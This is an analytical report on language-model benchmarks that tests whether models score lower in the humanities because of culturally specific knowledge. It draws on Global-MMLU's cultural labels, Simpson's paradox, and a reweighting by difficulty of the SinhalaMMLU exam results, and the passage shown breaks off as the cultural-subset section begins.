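# Culturally specific knowledge in language model evaluation: humanities and arts questions compared with science questions

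## How subject scores are made and what can lower them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks have a separate score for each group of school or university subjects, usually the humanities, the social sciences and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). On several benchmarks, models score lower on history, literature, drama, music or religion than on science.

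A low humanities score may reflect a lack of knowledge about a particular country rather than a weakness in the humanities. Questions about history or music are very often about one country's history or music, and a model trained on little text about that country may fail them for that reason alone. It might do just as badly on a question about the same country's birds. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a subject score is made.

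### From a question to a score

Each item in a multiple-choice knowledge test has a question, a few options, and a key that records which option counts as correct. The model picks one option per item, and a program compares each pick with the key. Accuracy is the percentage of picks that match, regardless of the model's reasons for choosing them.

Test programs can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in more than one way. In the older method, the program shows the model up to five solved examples, followed by the new question. It then records the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as the next piece of text. Newer models usually write out an answer. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test programs, generally uses a plain instruction without solved examples and lets the model work through the problem before it answers. A setting in which the model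 writes out intermediate steps like this is called a reasoning mode.

Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and 20% on one with five. This is the guessing floor. Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of the items and guesses on all the others. With *k* options its expected accuracy is

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*.

A score of 60% then corresponds to a *p* of about 47% on a four-option test but 50% on a five-option test, so equal scores on two exams need not mean equal knowledge. The floor also narrows gaps between subjects, so a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups of subjects on a four-option test amounts to about 13 points in *p*. The formula is only a rough guide, since a model can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer. Differences between subjects mean very little when scores are close to the floor.

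### MMLU and its subject groups

Many tests in this field take their format, and often their questions, from MMLU, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination and for graduate school admission. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly from educated guesses, that experts would score about 89.8%.

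Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects into humanities, social sciences, STEM and "other", which holds most of medicine and business. This report calls separate scores for such groups, or domains, a domain split. The first domain split was quite unlike the gap that later benchmarks found. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% overall, with 40.8% in the humanities and 36.7% in STEM. Nine of its ten worst subjects were STEM subjects heavy in mathematics or calculation. It could describe the rule for the order of arithmetical operations and still get the arithmetic wrong, and they speculated that it acquired "declarative knowledge more readily than procedural knowledge". It also scored especially low on professional law and on moral scenarios, a subject that tests judgments about whether someone has acted wrongly.

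By 2025, OpenAI listed MMLU scores of 90.2% for GPT-4.1 and 93.3% for o3 at its highest reasoning effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts frontier models at or above the human level on MMLU. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer options per question and a 10% chance of guessing correctly, the fifteen leading models all scored above 87%, with just over four points between the highest and lowest.

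An average near the ceiling can still hide a difference between domains, and by 2026 that difference had reversed in favor of STEM. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) gives MMLU scores for four recent models instructed to answer without reasoning. Each model scored higher in STEM (83.0% to 94.4%) than in the humanities (62.5% to 83.5%), by 11 to 21 points. Part of that lead may come from reasoning, because the models often reasoned despite the instruction, and did so most on STEM items.

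Which subjects count as humanities in these figures is a matter of convention. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the humanities as disciplines that rely on qualitative analysis and analytic methods instead of scientific, empirical ones. Their list has thirteen subjects: three school history courses, prehistory, world religions, philosophy, moral disputes, moral scenarios, formal logic, logical fallacies, jurisprudence, international law and professional law. It does not include literature, music or visual art. In Sri Lanka's school exams, by contrast, the humanities include religion and dance, and in *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark for Urdu, they include Urdu language and grammar, ethics and fine arts. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, chose their own subject labels, which included musicology and classical ballet. The humanities scores of two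 benchmarks can therefore cover almost entirely different subjects.

The division between STEM and other subjects does not match the division between reasoning and memory. As Paquin and Jain (2026) point out in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, college biology is a STEM subject that demands a good deal of recall, while formal logic falls outside STEM even though it requires chains of inference. They analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in STEM and ability in everything else, where 1 would mean that a single ability lay behind both. A model that is good at one is therefore nearly always good at the other. The difference still matters in practice, because picking the fifty best models by overall score misses roughly 22% of the fifty that are best at STEM.

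The average within a domain also depends on the item mix, meaning how many items each subject contributes. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of Kenya, uses a sample of MMLU whose humanities part has 57 items of professional law, nine of United States history and three of European history. If a model gets 60% of the law items and 90% of the history items right, pooling these 69 items gives 65%, while averaging the three subject scores gives 80%. A reader could mistake the lower figure for a general weakness in the humanities, when it mostly reflects a weakness in American law.

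### Culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic items

Whether a question belongs to the humanities is one thing, and whether it depends on a particular culture is another. The usual definitions for the second property come from Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*. An item is culturally sensitive if a correct answer requires at least one of three kinds of knowledge:

- cultural knowledge, of the beliefs, values, customs or artistic expressions of a particular group;
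- geographical or regional knowledge, of features that belong to a particular place;
- dialect knowledge, of slang, idioms or other speech peculiar to a region or community.

An item that requires none of these kinds of knowledge is culturally agnostic. At least three people judged each item, and a tag was kept if at least half of them applied it. By this measure, 28% of the MMLU items in the sample were culturally sensitive. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) adapts the labels to native benchmarks, whose questions were originally written in the language and country concerned. In that study, native speakers record separately what kind of knowledge an item needs and whether it is sensitive overall.

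"Sensitive" here does not mean offensive, foreign or obscure. A question about the American Civil War is as culturally sensitive as one about a village festival. The table shows four invented questions and their answers, without the wrong options.

| | Culturally sensitive | Culturally agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | For what kind of poem does the National Eisteddfod, the Welsh festival of poetry and music, award its Chair? (One in strict metre) | Every poem in a certain book rhymes. This poem does not rhyme. What follows? (It is not in the book) |
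| Science | Which flightless parrot lives only in New Zealand? (The kākāpō) | A car covers 100 km in two hours and then 80 km in one hour. What is its average speed? (60 km/h) |

Splitting scores by domain compares the rows of this table. If a test's humanities questions are mostly like the one about the Eisteddfod and its science questions are mostly like the one about the car, the split also comes very close to comparing the columns, so it cannot show on its own whether domain or cultural sensitivity matters. The question about the kākāpō, a parrot, illustrates that a culturally sensitive question can still be easy for a model, because English-language text about the bird is plentiful.

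### Four explanations for a low humanities score

Suppose a model is tested in Welsh and scores 85% in science and 65% in the humanities. The model may lack the facts, be weak in Welsh, or reason badly, or the test may be flawed. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each would produce different failures and require a different remedy.

If the model lacks the facts because it saw too little text about Welsh festivals, it will fail the Eisteddfod question in any language but handle the rhyming poem and the car without trouble. More local text in training should then help, as should lookup, in which a program finds a relevant document and gives it to the model. Reasoning should not help, because the model cannot work out a festival rule it never learned. Adding enough text may be difficult, however. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on about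 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, its accuracy on professional law rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%. RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), may have been too small to make use of the summaries, so the experiment is weak evidence of how today's models would respond.

A model can fail to produce a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). The strongest models had learned 95–98% of the facts but could not recall between a quarter and a third of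 them without reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had learned 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, almost as many as from popular ones, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had learned, compared with 84.6% for popular pages.

Reasoning closed part of this gap. In models built for it, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had learned but could not produce directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not learned. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two mechanisms. The extra text gives the model room for further computation, whatever its content, and writing down related facts leads the model towards the right one. So if a reasoning mode raises scores on plain factual questions, the model had probably learned the facts already and the problem was knowledge access, the ability to produce a learned fact when asked in a given language.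 If scores don't rise, missing knowledge becomes more likely. However, the figures come from Wikipedia, which leaves out a great deal of local history and custom, and models may never have learned those facts.

Weak language proficiency would also lower scores on culturally agnostic items. A model that reads Welsh badly should do worse on the car and rhyming-poem questions, although neither requires knowledge of any culture, and it should improve on both when they are translated into English. Culturally agnostic items are therefore the natural control, because a model that answers them as well in Welsh as in English can read the exam. A gap between domains is harder to interpret, since poor Welsh could lower the humanities score more than the science score even if every item were culturally agnostic. A calculation consists partly of numbers and symbols that look the same in every language,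 whereas a history item may begin with a long extract from a speech or a statute, as several in MMLU do.

If a model reasons poorly, it should fail items that take several steps, whatever their subject, and improve clearly on those items with a reasoning mode. It would answer the Eisteddfod and parrot questions correctly but get the car question wrong, perhaps by averaging 50 and 80 km/h to get 65. GPT-3 had roughly this weakness, which lowers science scores more than history scores. It can still lower a humanities score where the humanities include law and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) examined where step-by-step answers had helped models on MMLU and found that most of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or in the model's answer. Questions without mathematics gained little or nothing. Reasoning modes can therefore open a gap in favour of STEM without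 any decline in the humanities. The later findings on recall qualify this result, so a gain from reasoning now has to be traced to particular items before anyone can say whether it came from better inference or better recall.

That leaves the test. Here the prediction is that the gap will shrink or move when somebody changes the items and leaves the model alone. The item mix is one way in which this happens, and difficulty is another. Paquin and Jain estimate difficulty with a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

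P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty, and *a* a measure of how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Set *a* and θ to 1. An item of difficulty 0 then gives a 73% chance of success and an item of difficulty 1 gives 50%. Two domains that differed only in this respect would show a gap of 23 points for a model equally able in both, and one unit is less than half the standard deviation of difficulty across MMLU. The trouble is that these difficulties come from the models' own answers. They cannot reveal whether a humanities item is hard in itself or hard because models have read too little about its subject, and for that one needs the scores of people who sat the same exam.

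Leaked questions can also distort the comparison, since a model may remember an answer from a web page that reproduces the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a web search flagged 18.1% of the MMLU STEM questions it checked as leaked, compared with 10.3% in the humanities. A second method, which probed the models' memory of the questions directly, also gave STEM the highest figure, at 55.9% compared with 38.0% in the humanities. Such leaks inflate the science score and could account for part of a gap between the two subjects.

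Finally, a question or its answer key may be wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 items from each of the 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions are unclear, and some have two correct options. Others have none, possibly because the compilers dropped the right one when they cut five options to four. A model that answers a faulty item correctly loses the mark. In virology, where 57% of the checked items had errors, removing the faulty items raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 60% to 91%. Professional law also had faulty items, and its questions tend to involve an unstated assumption that American law applies. But removing the faulty items raised the same model's law score only from 75% to 77%, so they can account for very little of its trouble with law.

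## MMLU's own questions: how many depend on culture, and whose

MMLU is an English-language test that draws heavily on American exams, yet developers routinely use translations of it to measure models in other languages. A translated question still requires the same knowledge, so a model tested in Yoruba needs to know which Americans tend to vote. Singh and colleagues counted how many of MMLU's questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture, then compared how well models did on those questions and on the rest.

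Global-MMLU, the benchmark Singh and colleagues released, contains MMLU's roughly 14,000 test items in 42 languages, including the original English. Professional translators worked on 14 versions and volunteers on 11, while 16 came from Google Translate alone. Singh and colleagues added no new questions about other cultures, so their results apply to MMLU's original questions.

### The count by domain

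The count covers 50 randomly chosen items from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. About 200 annotators, some paid professionals and some volunteers, read the items in English. They tagged each item for any cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge it required, and chose the culture or region from a menu. Most items (96.4%) had more than three readers. The translated versions use the same labels.

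By this procedure 792 items were culturally sensitive, very unevenly spread over the domains. (Singh and colleagues divide MMLU's "other" group into medicine, business and general knowledge.)

| Domain | Items read | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
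| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| STEM | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 27.8% |

The paper's text gives 30 sensitive items in STEM instead of 23, but the column adds up to 792 only with 23. The overall figure of 28% is an average over subjects, because every subject contributed 50 items regardless of its size. The share among all MMLU questions could therefore be higher or lower.

Comparing humanities and STEM scores on MMLU therefore largely means comparing culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic items. About a third of the humanities items are agnostic, including all the sampled items in formal logic. Every sampled item in world religions and moral scenarios was culturally sensitive, as were more than 80% of those in philosophy, American history, and government and politics.

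Geography was the most common reason for the label. Of the 792 items, 54.7% required only geographical or regional knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge, and 0.5% only knowledge of dialect. The rest required a combination. One prehistory item asks for the name of an Arctic stone-tool tradition (the Denali Complex). An accounting item depends on knowledge of the American code of commercial law. An economics item about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop" business is American only in that phrase.

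### Mostly one country's culture

Most of this knowledge concerns the United States. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western, 4.0% South Asian, 3.1% East Asian, 2.7% Middle Eastern, 1.3% Latin American and 1.1% African. Within the Western group, 73.9% of the items required knowledge of the United States and 8% required knowledge of the United Kingdom. Of the region tags, 64.5% were North American and 20.4% European. The United States accounted for 89.6% of the North American group.

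These are percentages of tags, not of questions. Fewer than half of the sensitive items had any culture tag, so 86.5% of all sensitive items cannot require knowledge of Western culture, although Singh and colleagues word the result that way in places. Their introduction's claim that 28% of MMLU's questions require it is also wrong. The tags still show a clear tilt towards the United States.

This tilt probably makes the questions easier for a language model, because a lot of English-language text covers the American Constitution, as it does the kākāpō. If cultural questions are hard because training data is missing, MMLU's should be among the least affected.

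### Why the sensitive items looked easier

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from nine families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models five solved examples and had them answer without working through the problem. On average, the models scored higher on culturally sensitive questions than on culturally agnostic ones: 54.8% versus 51.3% for small models, 61.7% versus 59.1% for mid-size models, and 66.8% versus 61.6% for large open models.

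Singh and colleagues attribute this to the mix of subjects. Nearly half of the agnostic items are STEM, where models of that generation were comparatively weak, while most of the sensitive items come from the humanities and social sciences, where they were stronger. For example, Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, averaged 66.4%, scoring below that in most STEM subjects and above it in most humanities and social science subjects.

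Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version built to check the comparison, originally had 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic items in each of 15 languages, and now covers 23 languages. It omits the 14 subjects that had items of only one kind. It generally includes five sensitive and five agnostic items from each remaining subject, or one of each where a subject had only a single sensitive item. The two halves therefore cover the same subjects in about the same proportions. Models scored lower on the sensitive half of Lite, the reverse of the earlier result.

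A hypothetical model shows how both results could be true. It always scores five points lower on sensitive items than on agnostic items from the same group of subjects, and 20 points lower in STEM, medicine and business than in everything else. The first two rows of the table give its scores. The last two combine them, using the actual item counts in the full annotated set and subject mix in Lite.

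| | Agnostic items | Sensitive items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, social sciences, general knowledge | 75% | 70% | −5 |
| STEM, medicine, business | 55% | 50% | −5 |
| Full annotated set | 61.2% | 68.0% | +6.8 |
| Lite | 68.0% | 63.0% | −5 |

On the full set, the model scores almost seven points higher on sensitive items than on agnostic ones, even though it does worse on sensitive items within each group of subjects. This happens because 90% of the sensitive items come from its strong subjects, compared with 31% of the agnostic ones. It is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined in unequal proportions.

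The mix of items that hid the disadvantage in the earlier example can exaggerate it for newer models, which tend to be stronger in STEM than in the humanities. If the invented model's scores in STEM, medicine and business rose to 90% on agnostic items and 85% on sensitive ones, and its other scores stayed the same, it would score 85.4% on agnostic items and 71.5% on sensitive ones across the full set. That is a gap of 14 points, although the true disadvantage is still five. A reader who compared an old model with a new one on the full set might therefore conclude that models had become much worse at cultural questions.

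Lite is the better comparison, but it matches the halves by subject and not by difficulty, so the sensitive items within a subject could be harder for reasons unrelated to culture. It is also small: for a model that scores around 65%, the difference between two halves of 200 items each has a standard error of nearly five points. Adding languages helps less than adding new questions would, because each language has translations of the same questions. I think the reversal is good evidence that item mix produced the original advantage, but much weaker evidence of how large the disadvantage is within a subject.

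### Rankings and the spread across languages

If culturally sensitive items measure something distinct, models should rank in a different order on them. Singh and colleagues ranked the 14 models in each language on the whole annotated set, then on each subset. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive items, compared with 3.4 on the agnostic ones, and most moved by a single place. The average shifts of 7.3 and 3.7 positions that the paper reports are totals for all 14 models, so each model moved an average of about half a place on the sensitive items and a quarter of a place on the agnostic ones.

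The averages combine languages with very different results. In Chinese, 12 models changed rank on the sensitive items and four on the agnostic ones. In Italian, Japanese and Portuguese, seven to nine models changed rank on the sensitive items and none on the agnostic ones. In English, four models changed rank on each subset.

The method itself produces part of this contrast. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the set used for the reference ranking, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from it. The sensitive questions are the other 28%, and a random sample of that size would also change the ranking more than a random 72% would. The published rank tables don't include random samples for comparison.

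Lite avoids the problem, since each half supplies exactly half of the items. Averaging the entries in its table for seven models in 15 languages shows that 2.9 models changed rank on the agnostic half and 2.2 on the sensitive half, although Singh and colleagues write that rankings were still more volatile on the sensitive half. *Gold vs. Translation*, which tested 29 models on MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages, likewise found that models ranked in nearly the same order on the two subsets. Its correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 mean that roughly 95 to 97 of every 100 pairs of models were in the same order on both. That study included very small and very large models, which are easy to tell apart on any test, and this probably raised the correlations. Even so, the evidence that MMLU's cultural items change the ranking of models is weak.

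The evidence on differences between languages is firmer. Singh and colleagues measured how much each model's scores varied across languages, using the standard deviation. In languages with plentiful digital text, it averaged 3.21 points on agnostic items and 3.86 on sensitive ones. In languages with little text, it averaged 6.37 and 6.78. These differences between agnostic and sensitive items are modest, and the subject mix could explain them, because humanities questions are the longest in MMLU and give translators and models more text to get wrong. But the difference is larger on Lite, where the subjects match. The seven models' standard deviations averaged 7.7 points on the agnostic half and 10.4 on the sensitive half.

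So a model's score on American history questions depends more on the language of the question than its score on chemistry questions does. One possible reason is that the model may have learned American history mainly from English text and have trouble recalling it in other languages. Singh and colleagues also suggest that cultural references are harder to translate accurately. In their comparison of human and machine translations, models generally did better in French on culturally sensitive items that people had translated. In Yoruba, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translations, perhaps because much of the Yoruba text in their training was itself machine-translated.

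### How firm the labels are

All of these comparisons rely on the annotators' judgment of what counts as cultural. The annotators agreed on most subjects, and unanimously on anatomy. They disagreed on six, including American history, and disagreed most on moral scenarios. Items in moral scenarios are to be judged by "moral standards in the US", so Singh and colleagues regard them as Western. An annotator who thought most other societies would judge them the same way could reasonably have left the tag off.

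The agreement scores may understate how much the annotators agreed. Singh and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When almost every item belongs under one label, a few dissenting votes can make statistics of this type very low. *Gold vs. Translation* reports an example with Danish questions. All three annotators agreed on 84% of the items, yet a similar statistic was only 0.25, because nearly all the votes were for "sensitive". The votes on American history and moral scenarios were lopsided in the same way.

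Borderline items are a more practical concern. Lite counts an item as sensitive if its readers' votes tie, or if they split between several kinds of knowledge and none. *Gold vs. Translation* recounted the votes for 391 of Lite's 400 items. Under Lite's rule 191 of them are sensitive, but for 26 of those the most common answer was that no special knowledge was needed. The study also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an automatic annotator. It matched the human labels on 73.3% of the Lite items held back for testing and recognized 61.7% of the sensitive ones, even though the researchers had revised its instructions before the test because it overlooked terms from Western philosophy and unstated American assumptions. On questions from Nordic and Baltic tests, it matched the human labels 90.6% of the time. MMLU's cultural content is evidently harder to notice, perhaps because so much of it is taken for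 general knowledge.

The instructions told annotators to count references to philosophical concepts, such as David Hume's account of practical reason, as cultural, along with logical fallacies. Laws and imperial units counted as regional. Principles from the social sciences, such as the theory that social behavior is a process of exchange, did not count as cultural. It is hard to see why exchange theory should be treated differently from Hume's account, since both have a place of origin.

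The label depends on where knowledge comes from or applies, whereas a model's chance of having learned it depends on how widely people have written about it. Hume's philosophy counts as cultural under the label, although it is taught in universities around the world and written about in many languages. A county's folk songs also count, but they may survive only in a few archives and the memories of the people who sing them. Of the two, only the folk songs are likely to be missing from training data.

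The difference between the humanities and STEM remains however this dispute is resolved. Even if every sampled item in philosophy, moral disputes, moral scenarios, logical fallacies and jurisprudence were relabeled as culturally agnostic, at least 192 of the 650 humanities items (30%) would still be sensitive, compared with 2.4% in STEM.

### Newer models, and other cultures

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the leading models of 2024 but are now several generations old, and scores on Lite have since risen close to the ceiling. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 93.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without reasoning, at 92.7%. It breaks the results down by language but not by cultural sensitivity. Since the halves are equal in size, an overall score of 93.2% means the gap between the two halves could be at most 13.6 points, and only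 if every error fell in the same half. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions in MMLU.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models that accept audio on spoken versions of Lite's questions, varying the speaker's accent and gender and the order of the options. The models answered the sensitive items less consistently than the other half, above all when the order of the options changed. They may have guessed more on the sensitive items, since a model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. Consistency does not measure how many answers were right.

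MMLU cannot provide a score for most of the world's cultures. About 355 of the 2,850 annotated items have a culture tag. Based on the percentages above, at most about 14 of these concern South Asian culture and about four African culture, far too few to measure performance on either. The good results on MMLU's culturally sensitive items show that models can do well on questions mainly about US culture, but not how they would do on Sinhala drama or Basque music. For this reason, *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a comparison of 13 languages, keeps Global-MMLU's agnostic items as a control but takes its culturally sensitive items from native benchmarks.

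## Sri Lankan school exams: domain averages and the cultural subset

Sri Lankan pupils take exams in drama and theatre, indigenous dancing and oriental music, none of which is an MMLU subject. For *SinhalaMMLU*, Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025) collected 7,044 multiple-choice questions in 30 subjects from the country's exams and gave them to 26 language models. It is a native benchmark because all the questions were originally written in Sinhala, a language with its own script and more than 17 million speakers.

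Pramodya and colleagues conclude that models "struggle in culturally rich domains such as the Humanities". Their results by domain barely support this, since the best model scored higher in the humanities than in STEM. But the researchers also picked out the questions that depend most on Sri Lankan culture, and the same model did far worse on those than in any domain.

### The questions

Most of the questions come from past papers on the education ministry's learning website. Four annotators spent two months copying them, skipping any with a picture or a sound recording. They also skipped mathematics, which Sri Lankan exams rarely test with multiple-choice questions.

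SinhalaMMLU assigns difficulty by school grade. Questions from grades 6 to 8 are easy, those from grades 9 to 11 are medium, and those from grades 12 and 13 are hard. Grades 9 to 11 end in the Ordinary Level exam, and grades 12 and 13 lead to the Advanced Level exam, or A-Level, which decides university entrance. Hard questions usually have five options and the others four.

Three of the sample questions, shortened here, give an idea of the range:

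- **Arts.** Which of these is not a characteristic of Kandyan mural painting: composition in strips, flat colors in two dimensions, three-dimensional perspective, or figures in profile? (Three-dimensional perspective)
- **Sinhala.** In the old language of the threshing floor, what does *aluhan wadima* mean: tying oxen together to trample the crop, bringing in the rice in the early morning, drawing a ritual design with ashes, or removing the straw? (Drawing a ritual design with ashes)
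- **Physics.** Light above the cut-off frequency falls on a metal surface. What is the number of electrons it releases proportional to? (The number of photons that hit the surface)

The physics question is culturally agnostic and the other two are culturally sensitive. A model that knows nothing about Kandy could still narrow the mural question to two likely answers, because flat color and three-dimensional perspective contradict each other and one of them is probably the odd one out.

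The humanities domain has 3,419 questions, nearly half of the test. About 46% of these are on Buddhism, Buddhist civilization, Catholicism, Christianity and Islam, and the rest are on history, drama, dance, music and art. The domain has no philosophy or law, which make up much of MMLU's humanities. Sinhala language and literature is a separate domain. STEM has only 629 questions, all in general science, physics, chemistry and biology.

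### The scores by domain

The table gives the results for the two best models, both from 2024, and the average for all 26. The share of hard questions comes from the paper's counts by subject.

| Domain | Questions | Hard | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 1,084 | 26% | 77.55% | 71.32% | 31.79% |
| Business studies | 477 | 50% | 73.12% | 67.53% | 27.78% |
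| Humanities | 3,419 | 31% | 66.15% | 62.02% | 27.37% |
| Other | 1,038 | 50% | 65.58% | 61.44% | 28.07% |
| Language | 397 | 30% | 62.37% | 51.29% | 26.10% |
| STEM | 629 | 56% | 61.40% | 60.59% | 27.16% |

Claude scored lowest in STEM, almost five points below humanities. Its humanities score was low only compared with social science and business studies. Social science also includes local questions, such as a sample item on which constitutional reforms introduced a particular system of government to Sri Lanka.

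The averages for all models, 27.37% in the humanities and 27.16% in STEM, provide almost no information about either domain. Guessing on every question would yield about 23.4% in the humanities and 22.2% in STEM, where more of the questions have a fifth option, and 18 of the 26 models scored between 22.1% and 26.4% on the whole test. Most of the open models evidently could barely read Sinhala. Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B got exactly the same percentages in five of the six domains, including 22.18% in the humanities and 18.40% in STEM, most likely because both chose the same letter for practically every question. If so, their scores reflect only how often that letter was correct.

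Only eight models scored above 27% overall. Four of them did better in the humanities and four in STEM. All three proprietary models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku) were better in the humanities, while all three chat versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were better in STEM. These results show no consistent gap in either direction, unlike those for the Urdu exams in the next section, which show a large one.

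### Reweighting by difficulty

The domains also differ in difficulty. More than half of the STEM questions are at A-Level, compared with less than a third of the humanities questions. Claude's accuracy at each level shows how much this difference matters.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 1,189 | 1,155 | 1,074 |
| Claude's accuracy | 71.69% | 68.09% | 57.94% |
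| STEM questions | 167 | 112 | 350 |
| Claude's accuracy | 78.66% | 79.82% | 47.21% |

Claude did better in STEM by 7 points on easy questions and almost 12 on medium ones, but worse by about 11 on hard questions, which dominate the STEM average.

One way to put the domains on an equal footing is to give both the same mix of levels. The whole test has 1,893 easy, 2,585 medium and 2,566 hard questions, or 26.9%, 36.7% and 36.4%. Multiplying Claude's accuracy at each level by these shares gives

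humanities: 0.269 × 71.69 + 0.367 × 68.09 + 0.364 × 57.94 ≈ 65.4

STEM: 0.269 × 78.66 + 0.367 × 79.82 + 0.364 × 47.21 ≈ 67.6

The order reverses. Claude's lead of 4.8 points in the humanities becomes a lead of 2.3 points in STEM, although not one of its answers has changed. (The paper's counts by subject add up to 2,566 medium and 2,584 hard questions, so its summary seems to have swapped the two totals. Correcting this moves the results by a tenth of a point at most.)

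The same calculation for GPT-4o and two weaker models gives a mixed picture.

| Model | Humanities, reported | STEM, reported | Humanities, reweighted | STEM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.2% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 60.6% | 61.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.0% | 35.3% | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-chat | 39.8% | 45.6% | 39.3% | 49.9% |

Reweighting raises all four models' STEM scores relative to their humanities scores. GPT-4o, like Claude, switches from scoring higher in the humanities to scoring higher in STEM, and by a wider margin. Haiku remains slightly better in the humanities. Qwen already scored higher in STEM, and that gap nearly doubles. The STEM scores are based on few questions, so the difference between the two reweighted scores has a standard error of about two points for the top models. Claude's new lead in STEM could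 therefore easily be due to chance, while GPT-4o's lead of 5.6 points probably isn't.

The calculation assumes that questions from the same grade are equally hard in every subject, so that A-Level physics questions are as hard for physics pupils as A-Level drama questions are for drama pupils. Pupils' scores on each question would show whether this is true, but Pramodya and colleagues had none. The national pass rates they offer as a rough reference cover whole exams, including essays. The difficulty levels also differ in subject, with easy and medium STEM questions coming from general science and hard ones from physics, chemistry and biology. There are only 112 medium science questions, so a model's results on them may be a poor guide to how it would do on a thousand.

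The result also depends on the mix of easy, medium and hard questions. If the easy and medium questions keep their relative proportions, Claude scores higher in STEM than in the humanities whenever hard questions make up less than about 48% of the test. With STEM's own mix, it still scores two points higher in the humanities. Neither mix is the correct one, so it is better to report the levels separately. The two best models did clearly better in science below A-Level and clearly better in the humanities at A-Level.

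Part of the drop in science at A-Level probably comes from how Pramodya and colleagues ran the test. They took the first thing Claude or GPT-4o wrote as its answer, and for the open models they took the most probable option. No model could work through a problem before answering, which lowers scores mainly in physics and chemistry. Models with a reasoning mode would probably reverse much of the drop in those subjects.

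Scientific vocabulary may be another obstacle. Sinhala has its own standard terms, such as *plasmacchedanaya* for plasmolysis, the shrinking of a plant cell's contents as it loses water. Two Sinhala speakers who had studied science at A-Level rated how natural the language was in 100 of the exam's STEM questions, and the average was 97.3 out of 100. The average was 71.1 for 100 STEM questions from the Sinhala version of Global-MMLU, which transliterates the English word "plasmolysis". A model that learned biology in English might answer a question about the process correctly in English but miss it in Sinhala because of the unfamiliar term, so weak Sinhala can lower a science score too.

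The fifth option also lowers accuracy. When Pramodya and colleagues removed one wrong option at random from each hard question, accuracy on these questions rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for Claude and from 56.7% to 62.2% for GPT-4o. Better odds of guessing correctly would account for less than three points of either gain. Removing a random wrong option eliminates Claude's choice in a quarter of the questions it got wrong, or about 10% of the hard questions. If its other answers stayed the same, it must have switched to the correct answer in about 60% of those cases, so the correct answer was often its second choice. If the gain on hard questions was the same in every domain, the fifth option lowered Claude's accuracy by about 3.3 points in STEM and 1.9 in the humanities. That difference would explain about a third of its reported lead in the humanities.

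### The cultural subset

Domain averages also mix questions about Sri Lanka with questions that pupils anywhere might meet. Pramodya and colleagues therefore hand-picked 1,608 questions, 23% of the test, that require knowledge of Sinhala vocabulary, literature or "culturally embedded concepts". Most are about the country's history, theatre, music and dance, or the Sinhala language and its literature.

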